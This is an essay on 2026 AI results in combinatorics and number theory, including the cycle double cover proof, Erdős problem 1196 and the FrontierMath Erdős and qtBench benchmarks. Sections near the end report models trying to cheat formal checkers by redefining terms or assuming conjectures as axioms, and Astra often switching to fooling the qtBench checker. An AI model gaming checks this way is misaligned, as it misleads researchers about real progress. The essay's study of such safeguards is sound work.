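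The Mythos construction that Tao describes needs less number theory and gives a weaker result. It uses fields generated by i and the square roots of many primes. Their costs are higher than in Golod and Shafarevich's fields, so the number of primes that split has to grow along with the degree. All three constructions choose a number field and a set of primes, but they let different things grow:

| Construction | Degree of the field | Number of primes | Unit distances |
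|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Claude Mythos | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI's model | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c) |

The exponent in the Mythos construction still tends to 1, so the construction doesn't refute the conjecture that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)). It does refute a sharper conjecture of Erdős, that the maximum is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. Levent Alpöge wrote a one-page refutation, and Reservoir, an index of software for Lean, lists a complete formal version of it. Tao notes that using Golod and Shafarevich's fields in the Mythos construction gives the full strength of OpenAI's result. He can easily imagine people or AI finding the weaker construction first and then improving it. If so, there was a useful intermediate step between Erdős's grid and OpenAI's result, though trying one field at a time would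 never have revealed it.

People soon used fields of growing degree to refute another well-known conjecture. The sum-product conjecture concerns how many different sums and how many different products can be formed from pairs of numbers in a finite set. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 sums but 42 products, while the first ten powers of two, starting from 1, give only 19 products but 55 sums. The conjecture says that for every fixed c below 2, at least one of the two counts exceeds N^c when the set's size N is large enough. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are less than N^c for some fixed c below 2. The numbers come from fields whose degree grows roughly like log N. Since they aren't whole numbers, the conjecture for whole numbers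 is unaffected.

*Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that an AI agent later refuted the same conjecture on its own, with a person checking the proofs. People had already published a disproof, so the conjecture was at least known to be false.

The technique doesn't transfer easily to every related problem. Sawin considered using it to find sets with fewer distinct distances than a grid. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime factor doubles the number of choices. For distinct distances, a prime factor of size p reduces the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, which is too little to offset the loss from using a larger field. He found a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions.

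The disproof also did not change the upper bound of n^(4/3). A week after the announcement, Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, tried to show that no sets of points reach it, but the attempt is incomplete. The plan was to assume that some do and work backwards through the standard proof to a contradiction, an approach that had worked for a similar problem about dot products.

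## AI proofs of statements about infinitely many cases

Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was only a disproof, which suggests a narrower objection than the one about search spaces. According to this objection, AI can settle a question by finding something, such as a colouring, a matrix or a counterexample, but cannot prove general statements.

By the summer of 2026, AI-assisted papers reported more proofs than disproofs. Jin and colleagues reviewed 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August and found 1,712 whose authors credited AI with a substantive contribution to the mathematics. These papers reported 510 full solutions to named open problems, far more of them in combinatorics than in any other field. Of these solutions, 329 proved the conjecture and 181 disproved it. The counts rely on the authors' own descriptions, and some of the proved conjectures state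 only that a certain object exists, so the counts alone don't answer the objection. Two of the year's proofs are short enough to examine in detail.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is *primitive* if no member divides another. The numbers 4, 6 and 9 form a primitive set, and so do the primes. Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. The set 4, 6, 9 scores about 0.32 and the primes score about 1.64. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the primes, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

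In Problem 1196, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the set's score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. No limit below 1 would work, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors (counting repeats) form a primitive set whose members are all at least 2ᵏ and whose score approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman proved in 2023 that the limit is at most about 1.40, still 40% above the conjectured value, according to Heise's *Creative solution*.

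In April 2026 Liam Price, who had worked on the hypergraph problem with Kevin Barreto, gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics. He told *Scientific American* that he hadn't known what the problem was ("An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI"). Barreto realised that the answer was special and alerted experts.

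People who worked on the problem had usually begun by translating it from whole numbers into a continuous setting. According to Terence Tao, the model stayed with whole numbers and used tools related to the *LYM inequality*, a standard result about collections of sets. The subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4} illustrate the idea behind it. Adding the four numbers to the empty set in random order gives a path of sets, each containing the ones before it. The path includes exactly one of the six pairs, so each pair has a 1/6 chance of being on it, and every other subset has a higher chance. If no set in a collection contains another, the path can include at most one member of the collection, so the members' chances add up to at most 1. Since each chance is at least 1/6, the collection has at most six members. This argument covers all 65,536 collections of subsets without checking them individually.

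For problem 1196 the path runs through whole numbers, and each step is a division. In outline:

1. Start from a suitably random, extremely large number.
2. From a number n, divide by one of the prime powers that divide it, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, the process divides by 2 or by 4 with a probability of 28% each, and by 3 with a probability of 44%. These probabilities always add up to 1, because log n is the sum of the logarithms of n's prime factors. Continue until reaching 1.
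3. Every number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path meets a primitive set at most once. The chances of passing through its members add up to at most 1.
4. For a large number a, the chance of passing through a is very close to 1/(a log a), which is exactly what a contributes to Erdős's score. The relative error is at most a constant divided by log a. The score is therefore at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x.

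The fourth step depends on how prime powers are distributed. To reach a, the path must come from aq for some prime power q. If the chance of passing through each aq is 1/(aq log aq), then multiplying it by the probability of then dividing by q, and summing over all q, gives 1/(a log a) with a small error. The estimate needed for this sum dates from the nineteenth century.

This is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position. Heise reports Tao's view that the proof shows a closer connection between Markov chains and the factors of whole numbers than earlier papers had made explicit. Scientific American quotes him as saying that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem may have been easier than expected. He thought it was too early to judge the long-term significance. Lichtman called the raw output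 "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then wrote a shorter proof. Lean has also verified the result.

To prove this theorem, the model had to find an argument that covers every primitive set at once. Checking sets individually could not have proved it, however many were checked, and no single set could have refuted the conjecture, because it concerns only what happens as x grows.

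### The cycle double cover conjecture

A *bridge* is an edge whose removal disconnects part of a graph from the rest, like the only road between two towns. A graph without one is *bridgeless*. A *cycle* is a closed loop that doesn't visit any point twice, and a *cycle double cover* is a list of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. A graph with a bridge can't have a cycle double cover, because no cycle contains a bridge. The conjecture is that every bridgeless graph has one.

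A simple example is the graph of four points with an edge between every two. It can be drawn as a triangular pyramid, where every edge borders two of the four triangular faces, so the faces form a double cover. The three cycles that visit all four points form another. If the points are numbered 1 to 4, these cycles are 1–2–3–4, 1–2–4–3 and 1–3–2–4, each returning to 1 at the end. The edge between 1 and 2, for instance, belongs to only the first two cycles.

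The same idea works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without crossings, using the borders of its regions, but most graphs can't be drawn that way. Several mathematicians posed the general conjecture independently in the 1970s, though *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem is at least 80 years old.

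OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026 and credited it entirely to its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* gives the full instructions. OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof exists, which is a short hint in Gowers's sense. The model could run up to 64 agents (copies working in parallel). Most of them were not to know which approach looked best, so that they wouldn't all pursue it. If an approach depended on an unproved lemma as hard as the conjecture, the model had to mark it as blocked until someone proposed a new way forward. Other agents had to look for errors in every proposed proof, using a list of likely mistakes such as a reduction that introduces a bridge. Checking every graph up to some fixed size would not count. OpenAI also told the model to spend at least eight hours before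 considering giving up, but the run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

### How the proof works

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is about three pages long. It uses eight labels, the three-digit binary strings from 000 to 111. Labels add digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0, so 011 + 110 = 101, and any label added to itself gives 000.

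1. It's enough to consider graphs in which every point has exactly three edges. This was a standard reduction.
2. Give every edge a label other than 000 so that the three labels at each point add up to 000. P. A. Kilpatrick and François Jaeger independently proved in the 1970s that every bridgeless graph has such a labelling, which is a kind of *flow*.
3. Now try to replace each edge's label with a pair of different labels, so that at every point each of the eight labels occurs in either none or two of the three pairs. If this works, take all the edges whose pair includes 000. Every point has either none or two of these edges, so they form separate cycles. Do the same for the other seven labels. Each edge has two labels in its pair, so it belongs to exactly two of all these cycles.
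4. At any single point, such pairs are easy to choose. If the edges have labels x, y and z, pick any label t. Give the first edge the pair t + y and t + z, the second t + x and t + z, and the third t + x and t + y.
5. Every edge has two ends, and the choices of t at those ends may give it different pairs. Requiring the pairs to agree gives three equations for each edge, one for each digit.
6. Prove that these equations always have a solution.

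On the four-point graph, suppose the edges 1–2 and 3–4 have the label 001, the edges 1–3 and 2–4 have 010, and the other two have 011. If t is 000 at every point, the pairs already agree. The edges whose pair includes 001 are the four labelled 010 or 011, and they form the cycle 1–3–2–4. Using 010 or 011 in place of 001 gives the other two four-point cycles.

Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, shows how to get the flow in the second step for a graph that stays connected when any two edges are removed. Such a graph has three spanning trees with no edge common to all three. Each edge outside the first tree forms a loop with edges of that tree. The first digit of an edge's label is 1 if the edge lies on an odd number of these loops. The second and third trees give the other digits in the same way. Every edge is outside at least one tree and lies on only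 one of that tree's loops, so at least one of its digits is 1. The labels at a point add up to 000 because every loop through the point uses two of its edges.

Most of the new work is in the last step. A graph with 100 points has 150 edges and therefore 450 equations. It also has 450 unknown digits: three for each point's t, and one for each edge to record which way round its two pairs match. Even with as many unknowns as equations, there may be no solution, because the equations may contradict one another. For equations of this kind, that happens only when some of them add up to 0 = 1.

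Suppose, then, that the left sides of some selected equations cancel to 0. The right side of their sum is a sum of contributions from the points. The proof shows that a point contributes 1 if an odd number of its edges have a selected equation, and 0 otherwise. Adding these contributions counts each edge with a selected equation twice, once at each end, so the total is even. Since 1 + 1 = 0, the right side is also 0. The equations can never add up to 0 = 1, so they have a solution.

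This argument also makes it easy to find a double cover for a particular graph. In a graph with 100 points, each of the 150 edges can be assigned any of 28 pairs, so there are about 10²¹⁷ possible assignments. Given the flow, a program can find one that works by solving the 450 equations, which takes fewer than 100 million simple steps.

### Checking the proof and judging it

OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem is three pages long, so a graph theorist can check it by hand. Within two weeks, Geelen rewrote the argument to clarify it for himself (*OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, 2026). In August, Oum published a version that advanced undergraduates should be able to follow. It uses only two earlier theorems without proving them.

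*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Noga Alon as saying that the conjecture had received a lot of attention and that, "surprisingly, the proof is short". Alon called the proof another impressive example of how AI is changing mathematical research. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can keep people from spending time on it. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

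Thomas Bloom gave a similar explanation. He thought mathematicians could have found the proof in the 1980s, and he traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper by Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and Jaeger that OpenAI didn't cite. He could imagine a mathematician trying the most natural labelling, finding that the equations failed, and giving up because they had expected failure. An AI system would keep trying small variations. This explanation is plausible, but it was easier to give once the proof was known.

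The proof sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, one for each label, with no edge used twice in the same group. Another conjecture, still open, says that five groups are always enough. Four are not enough for the Petersen graph, which has ten points. Oum points out that the method also doesn't immediately prove Adrian Bondy's conjecture that a graph with n points and at most one edge between any two needs at most n − 1 cycles.

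### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI had chosen problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and it published a Lean proof for each. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

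One of the ten results is close to combinatorics. A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate the way its operations combine, to any desired accuracy. Astra proved that not every group is sofic, which had been an open question. Another of the ten results disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines the group.

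Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their unpublished work. Lean can't resolve this dispute because it doesn't record where ideas came from. If the researchers are right, the results are still true, but they are weaker evidence that AI can find such proofs by itself.

### Dean and Naibo's two claims

Dean and Naibo claimed that machine successes were brute-force searches and settled only existence statements. The claim about existence statements is easier to test because it depends only on each theorem's statement.

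| Result | Form of the statement | What checking cases one by one could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover theorem | Every bridgeless graph has a double cover | Refute it, if it had been false |
| Erdős problem 1196 | For every margin above 1 there is an x such that every primitive set with members of at least x scores within that margin | Neither prove nor refute it |
| Unit distance disproof | For some exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more unit distances than that power of their size | Neither prove nor refute it |
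| Existence of a non-sofic group | There is a group that no rearrangements of finite sets can imitate closely | Neither prove nor refute it |

The cycle double cover theorem is a universal statement (Π₁), since a finite search could determine whether any one graph has a double cover. Problem 1196 has a more complicated logical form as Erdős and his colleagues stated it, but it becomes universal once a proof gives an explicit formula for the margin, much as Ramsey's theorem does with an explicit bound. The non-sofic group result asserts that an object exists but, like the unit distance disproof, it has no witness that a program could check. Even for a specific group, a proof must rule out approximations by finite sets of every size.

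Dean and Naibo's 2024 paper had already dealt with one universal statement, FunSearch's lower bound on the growth of cap sets, which holds in every dimension. They point out that the search only had to find a single finite object, and an existing theorem extended the result to all dimensions. That defence doesn't work for the cycle double cover theorem. No existing theorem could turn one finite object into double covers for all graphs, so the model had to prove the general step itself.

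It is harder to say whether these were brute-force searches. Some agents proposed proofs and others tried to break them, which is a form of generating and testing. The model also had general training, which Dean and Naibo associate with brute force. But they also expect a brute-force search to ignore the content of the problem and to run through too many steps for a person to follow. An agent that converts flows into pairs of labels is using facts about graphs. The search was also small compared with the number of possible texts. If all 64 agents had written a hundred words a second for an hour, they would have produced about 23 million words, while an alphabet of 100 symbols allows about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts as long as the finished proof.

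Dean and Naibo contrasted brute force with the ways people have usually settled longstanding questions, such as analogy and methods borrowed from apparently unrelated fields. The argument that settled Problem 1196 applied a random process to the factors of whole numbers, and the one that settled the unit distance conjecture used algebraic number theory. Both look much more like the human methods than like brute force. Dean and Naibo also list creating new theories, but none of the arguments described here did that.

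The Riemann hypothesis, one of their examples of a hard open question, is also equivalent to a universal statement. Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### A proof is also a witness

Dean and Naibo can reply that any proof is itself a finite witness, so the three-page proof the model found is one, and the claim about existence statements still holds. They had stated most of this reply before these results.

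The reply preserves the search-space objection only by making it apply to every theorem ever proved, including those people proved without computers. The objection then gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people, or to do worse on universal statements than on others. The reply also weakens the original objection. The space of possible proofs is infinite, so a machine that finds a proof has succeeded in a larger space than any set of colourings.

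Dean and Naibo had a more specific reason to expect trouble with general statements. Proofs about all whole numbers often use *induction*, which shows that a property passes from each number to the next. The property needed can be much more complicated than the statement being proved, and no program can calculate in advance how complicated it must be. They thought that automated provers would have no advantage over people in finding it, and that the provers of 2024 lacked people's ability to reason their way to it. The cycle double cover proof gives little evidence of how well AI handles this obstacle, because the model didn't have to find a difficult induction for either the reduction to points with three edges or the existence of the flow, which were both already known.

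These proofs are also consistent with the worst-case theorems, which do not imply that any of these particular conjectures is hard. The theorems still imply that nobody can guarantee a method that works for every conjecture.

Bloom suggested a different limit. He expected AI to keep settling conjectures that need only existing theory, "plus a lot of patience and belief", but thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems. The Riemann hypothesis does not easily fit that description. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still leaves thirteen of its steps as assumptions, so this does not seem to be a short proof that everyone had overlooked. How much of it is new theory will be clearer once mathematicians have understood it.

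The objection is still right about programs that only check cases. It also has force when a statement has no proof short enough to find, but whether a statement covers finitely or infinitely many cases is a poor guide to whether it has such a proof. The cycle double cover theorem covers infinitely many graphs and has a three-page proof. Neither people nor machines have been able to determine whether every colouring of the edges among 45 points with two colours contains five points joined only by edges of one colour, although there are finitely many colourings to check.

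## What success rates say about AI and open problems

According to the search-space objection, machines cannot solve certain problems at all, so one correct solution to such a problem would refute it. But most people who ask whether AI can make progress on open problems want to know more than whether it can solve one, and each further claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
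| AI can solve some open problems | One correct proof of a statement that really was open, however many other attempts failed |
| AI can solve a problem that somebody has chosen | A list of problems fixed in advance, a known budget, and a report of every attempt |
| The AI's idea was new | A search of the literature, and a comparison by experts who know it |
| People now understand more | Mathematicians who can explain why the result is true, and preferably use the method elsewhere |

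Announcements usually support only the claim that AI can solve some open problems. OpenAI presented ten solved problems in August 2026 without saying how many it had tried. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had also tried other major problems without success.

Surveys of papers also leave out most failures, because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem on which they got nowhere. Jin and colleagues counted 510 full solutions, or 71% of the named open problems in papers where AI had contributed to the mathematics, but we can infer very little from this figure about the chance of success.

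### Problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, because an old solution in unfamiliar terminology can be very hard to track down, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything.

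Problem 281 is a less clear-cut case. GPT-5.2 Pro proved it in January 2026, and at first nobody could find an earlier solution. A reader of the site then noticed that the answer follows from two old theorems, one of which Erdős himself had proved with Harold Davenport in the 1930s. The model's proof was different, so it probably wasn't a copy, but the problem had been open only in the sense that nobody had put the two theorems together. Problem 397, also solved that month, turned out to be an old Chinese contest question. A specialist searching research journals would have had little reason to check contest problems.

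A language model may also have learned a solution during training without its developers knowing. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and they say it can be hard to judge where a particular proof belongs. Testing models on problems that are still open rules out simple copying, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof contains a new idea.

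In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says that the model behind the company's unit distance disproof "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Most good papers by people aren't fundamentally new by that standard either.

### Why 13 out of 700 is not a proof rate

Google DeepMind carried out one of the first large studies that counted attempts. Its agent Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and then checks and revises them, went through 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It produced a useful result on 13 of them, or about 2%, but nine of those results were existing solutions that Aletheia had either found or rediscovered. Liu counts four open problems that it solved autonomously, or about 0.6% of the 700.

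The 700 problems are also an unreliable denominator for a success rate, because some already had solutions and others had flawed statements. Aletheia discarded most of its own answers before any person saw them, so any correct proofs among them were not counted. Of the 200 remaining answers that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading that Erdős could not have intended, often one that made the problem trivial. The other 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

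In January 2026 Terence Tao estimated that AI tools succeeded on about one or two per cent of Erdős problems, mostly easier ones. That estimate can't serve as a baseline for later scores because both the models and the list of open problems have changed. AI systems and people keep removing the easier problems from the list, so newer models face a harder set.

### What a Lean check settles

Aletheia gave 50 correct answers to the wrong question, which shows that the statement needs as much care as the proof. A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker also can't determine whether the result is new or important.

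In an experiment described by Adamczewski and Bloom, a proof-searching agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean at the time, and it settled nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, the answer depends on the meaning of "density". A set's exact density is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the numbers up to n that belong to it. If that share keeps swinging between, say, 20% and 60%, the set has no exact density, but it has a lower density of 20% and an upper density of 60%. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. Lean accepted both proofs, and both are correct. The version for lower density remains open.

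The same kind of dispute arose over a much larger proof in September 2026, when OpenAI released a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. According to Liu, critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Checking the proof can't resolve that disagreement.

A model can also try to cheat a formal checker by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by assuming the conjecture as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, guards against this with a program called Comparator. It requires the submitted theorem to match a trusted copy of the statement exactly, including every definition the theorem relies on. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's trusted core.

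### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Erdős problems had become something of a central, though informal, benchmark for AI in mathematics. The new benchmark, released in September 2026, has 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his site. He chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

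Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models worked without human help or internet access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, settled none.

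A score of zero depends on the format and the budget as well as the model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, using up to 64 agents in parallel and writing the proof in ordinary prose. On this benchmark, a model can find a correct argument and still fail, because it has to translate it into Lean and may first have to formalize standard theorems missing from Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom say the scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

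They also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. In total, it settled five of the conjectures at least once. In the table, a graph is *bipartite* if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour.

| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all the subsets of n whole numbers up to N have different sums, N is at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
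| 74 | However slowly f(n) grows without limit, some graph needs infinitely many colours even though deleting at most f(n) edges makes any n of its points bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers involve a number of different primes that grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
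| 571 | For every fraction a from 1 up to but not including 2, there is a bipartite graph such that the most edges n points can have without containing it grows like nᵃ | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success that cost less than $300 was on problem 74 or 126, and Astra solved those two every time, so a repeat with the same budget would probably give the same score. The benchmark's software calculated Astra's costs at a cheaper model's rates, and the failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. Adamczewski and Bloom counted a solution only if its true cost was at most $300, which excluded the first disproof of problem 1.

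Erdős called problem 1, which dates from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 16 subsets with 16 different sums, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that replacing the powers of 2 with other numbers, while keeping all the sums different, can never reduce the largest member by more than some fixed factor. Astra proved that the reduction can be by as large a factor as one likes if the set is large enough, which no single set could have shown.

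Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, turned out to have a short proof. For k = 4, it states that any graph with more edges than points contains every tree on four points. Separate triangles show that the limit can't be lower, since they have exactly as many edges as points and contain no tree on four points. Suppose a graph has n points and m edges, and consider all n! ways to put its points in order:

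1. For each order, count the edges at the first point. Every point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and adding up the edges at all the points counts each edge twice. The total is therefore 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Choose a tree on k points. Astra proved by induction that this total is at most (k − 2)n! plus a second count, which is zero if the graph does not contain the tree.
3. If the tree is missing, 2m(n − 1)! is therefore at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2.

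Mathematicians had proved many special cases, so this wasn't a forgotten problem. Astra disproved problem 74 by proving a general theorem that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours are enough for every graph of the kind described. Counting proofs and disproofs separately would therefore misclassify the result.

Astra completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, and all 172 failed. If each attempt had had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would have been only about 3%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five.

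The choice of problems strongly affects a score, as First Proof shows. This project tests AI on results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. On seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. All ten were known to have short proofs, while some of the 68 Erdős conjectures may have no proof or disproof.

### When a correct answer isn't a solution

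Some open problems in combinatorics call for an explanation, which a proof checker can't recognise. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues published qtBench, a set of 29 open problems, in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (October 2026). Most involve finding what the coefficients of certain polynomials count.

One of their solved examples concerns *Dyck paths*, which are routes from the bottom left corner of a square grid to the top right that go only up or right and never go below the diagonal. A 3-by-3 grid has five of them. Algebra gives the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³, whose coefficients also add up to five. The coefficients count the paths by the number of whole squares between each path and the diagonal. One path has no squares, two have one square, one has two squares, and one has three.

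A program could also match the polynomial by listing the five paths in any order and assigning 0 to the first, 1 to the next two, and so on. Even if Lean certified that such a rule works for grids of every size, the problem would still be open, because the rule would explain nothing. Cainelli and colleagues therefore used a program to check the numbers and a language model to judge whether each rule was natural. In a test with 102 made-up submissions, half of them cheats, the model classified every one correctly. The researchers still require an expert to review anything that passes.

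GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each problem, and none of its proposals passed both checks. Cainelli and colleagues also worked with OpenAI, whose unreleased system returned proposals for 21 problems. The researchers judged ten of these to be genuine solutions and four to be cheating, and they were still assessing the other seven. Three of the ten showed that the requested rule can't exist. The rule would have to give each coefficient of a polynomial as a count, which can't be negative, but the polynomial has a negative coefficient (−528 in one case) beyond the range that anyone had computed.

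The scores of zero and ten out of 29 don't measure the difference between the two models, because OpenAI's runs also used a different setup and can't be reproduced. OpenAI's score of ten also rests on an informal assessment. Cainelli and colleagues had expected public models to solve none of the problems and had not expected notable results from OpenAI's system either.

Both systems often cheated. Once Astra had treated a problem as too hard, it often switched to trying to fool the checker. Astra recognised cheating very reliably when acting as the judge, so Cainelli and colleagues blame poor alignment rather than a lack of understanding. Whatever the cause, an automatic score for a problem like this can rise without any mathematical progress.

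### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

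OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, which is about 9% of the 4,000 problems attempted. Dividing the number of manuscripts by 4,000 would overstate the success rate at 18%, because several manuscripts can belong to one result. The 9% isn't a proof rate either, since about half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them, according to Liu. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists 37 families in combinatorics, containing 50 papers. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

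OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the construction it affected. According to Liu, OpenAI revised another fourteen within days, and an AI verification agent that Liu helped to develop found mistakes in eleven of the preprints. These numbers are small beside 722, but the error rate won't be known until someone has checked the rest. A mistake may also be easy to repair. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

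The October release overlaps with the Erdős benchmark. Three of the benchmark's 68 conjectures concern the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. One family in the release has the title "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors", a result that would refute the conjecture that the answer is 5. Astra had failed to settle any of the three a few weeks earlier, so a benchmark score can go out of date quickly.

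Human understanding grows much more slowly than the number of results. Cainelli and colleagues found the material they received from OpenAI poorly written and say that it takes substantial work to understand and rewrite. They want to share it with researchers willing to do that work, and they urge others not to build on the results until someone has done it. Such work can also add to a proof. While trying to understand Astra's linear algebra for problem 1, Bloom restated the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He describes his explanations of all five solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers. So far, there is little evidence that most of the 722 manuscripts have improved people's understanding.

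### Why AI has succeeded

Neglect explains many of the early successes. DeepMind's team concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Bloom agrees that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were forgotten until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. But neglect doesn't explain the results on the Erdős–Sós conjecture or the unit distance problem. Many people had worked on these, and at most they had neglected a particular approach.

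Broad knowledge clearly mattered for the unit distance problem, where the model applied number theory to a question in geometry. It seems to have mattered less for the benchmark, since the solutions to problems 74 and 126 use only elementary methods and the proof of Erdős–Sós is a counting argument.

Repeated attempts also helped. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts, so a single try could easily have missed them. An AI system can keep trying without the boredom or career concerns that might stop a mathematician. But 172 attempts on other problems failed, so repetition often isn't enough, at least with the same model and similar budgets.

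When answers are easy to check, researchers can discard thousands of wrong ones and keep a few right ones. But easy checking can't fully explain success, because all five models on the Erdős benchmark had the same checker and nominal budget, and only Astra succeeded. Astra's attempts cost more than planned, but its two counted solutions each cost less than $300. Astra most likely succeeded because it was better at finding and formalising proofs. Nobody has run an experiment that separates this from the other factors, for example by varying the budget and the library of papers for the same model and problems.

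### Whether Erdős problems are a fair test

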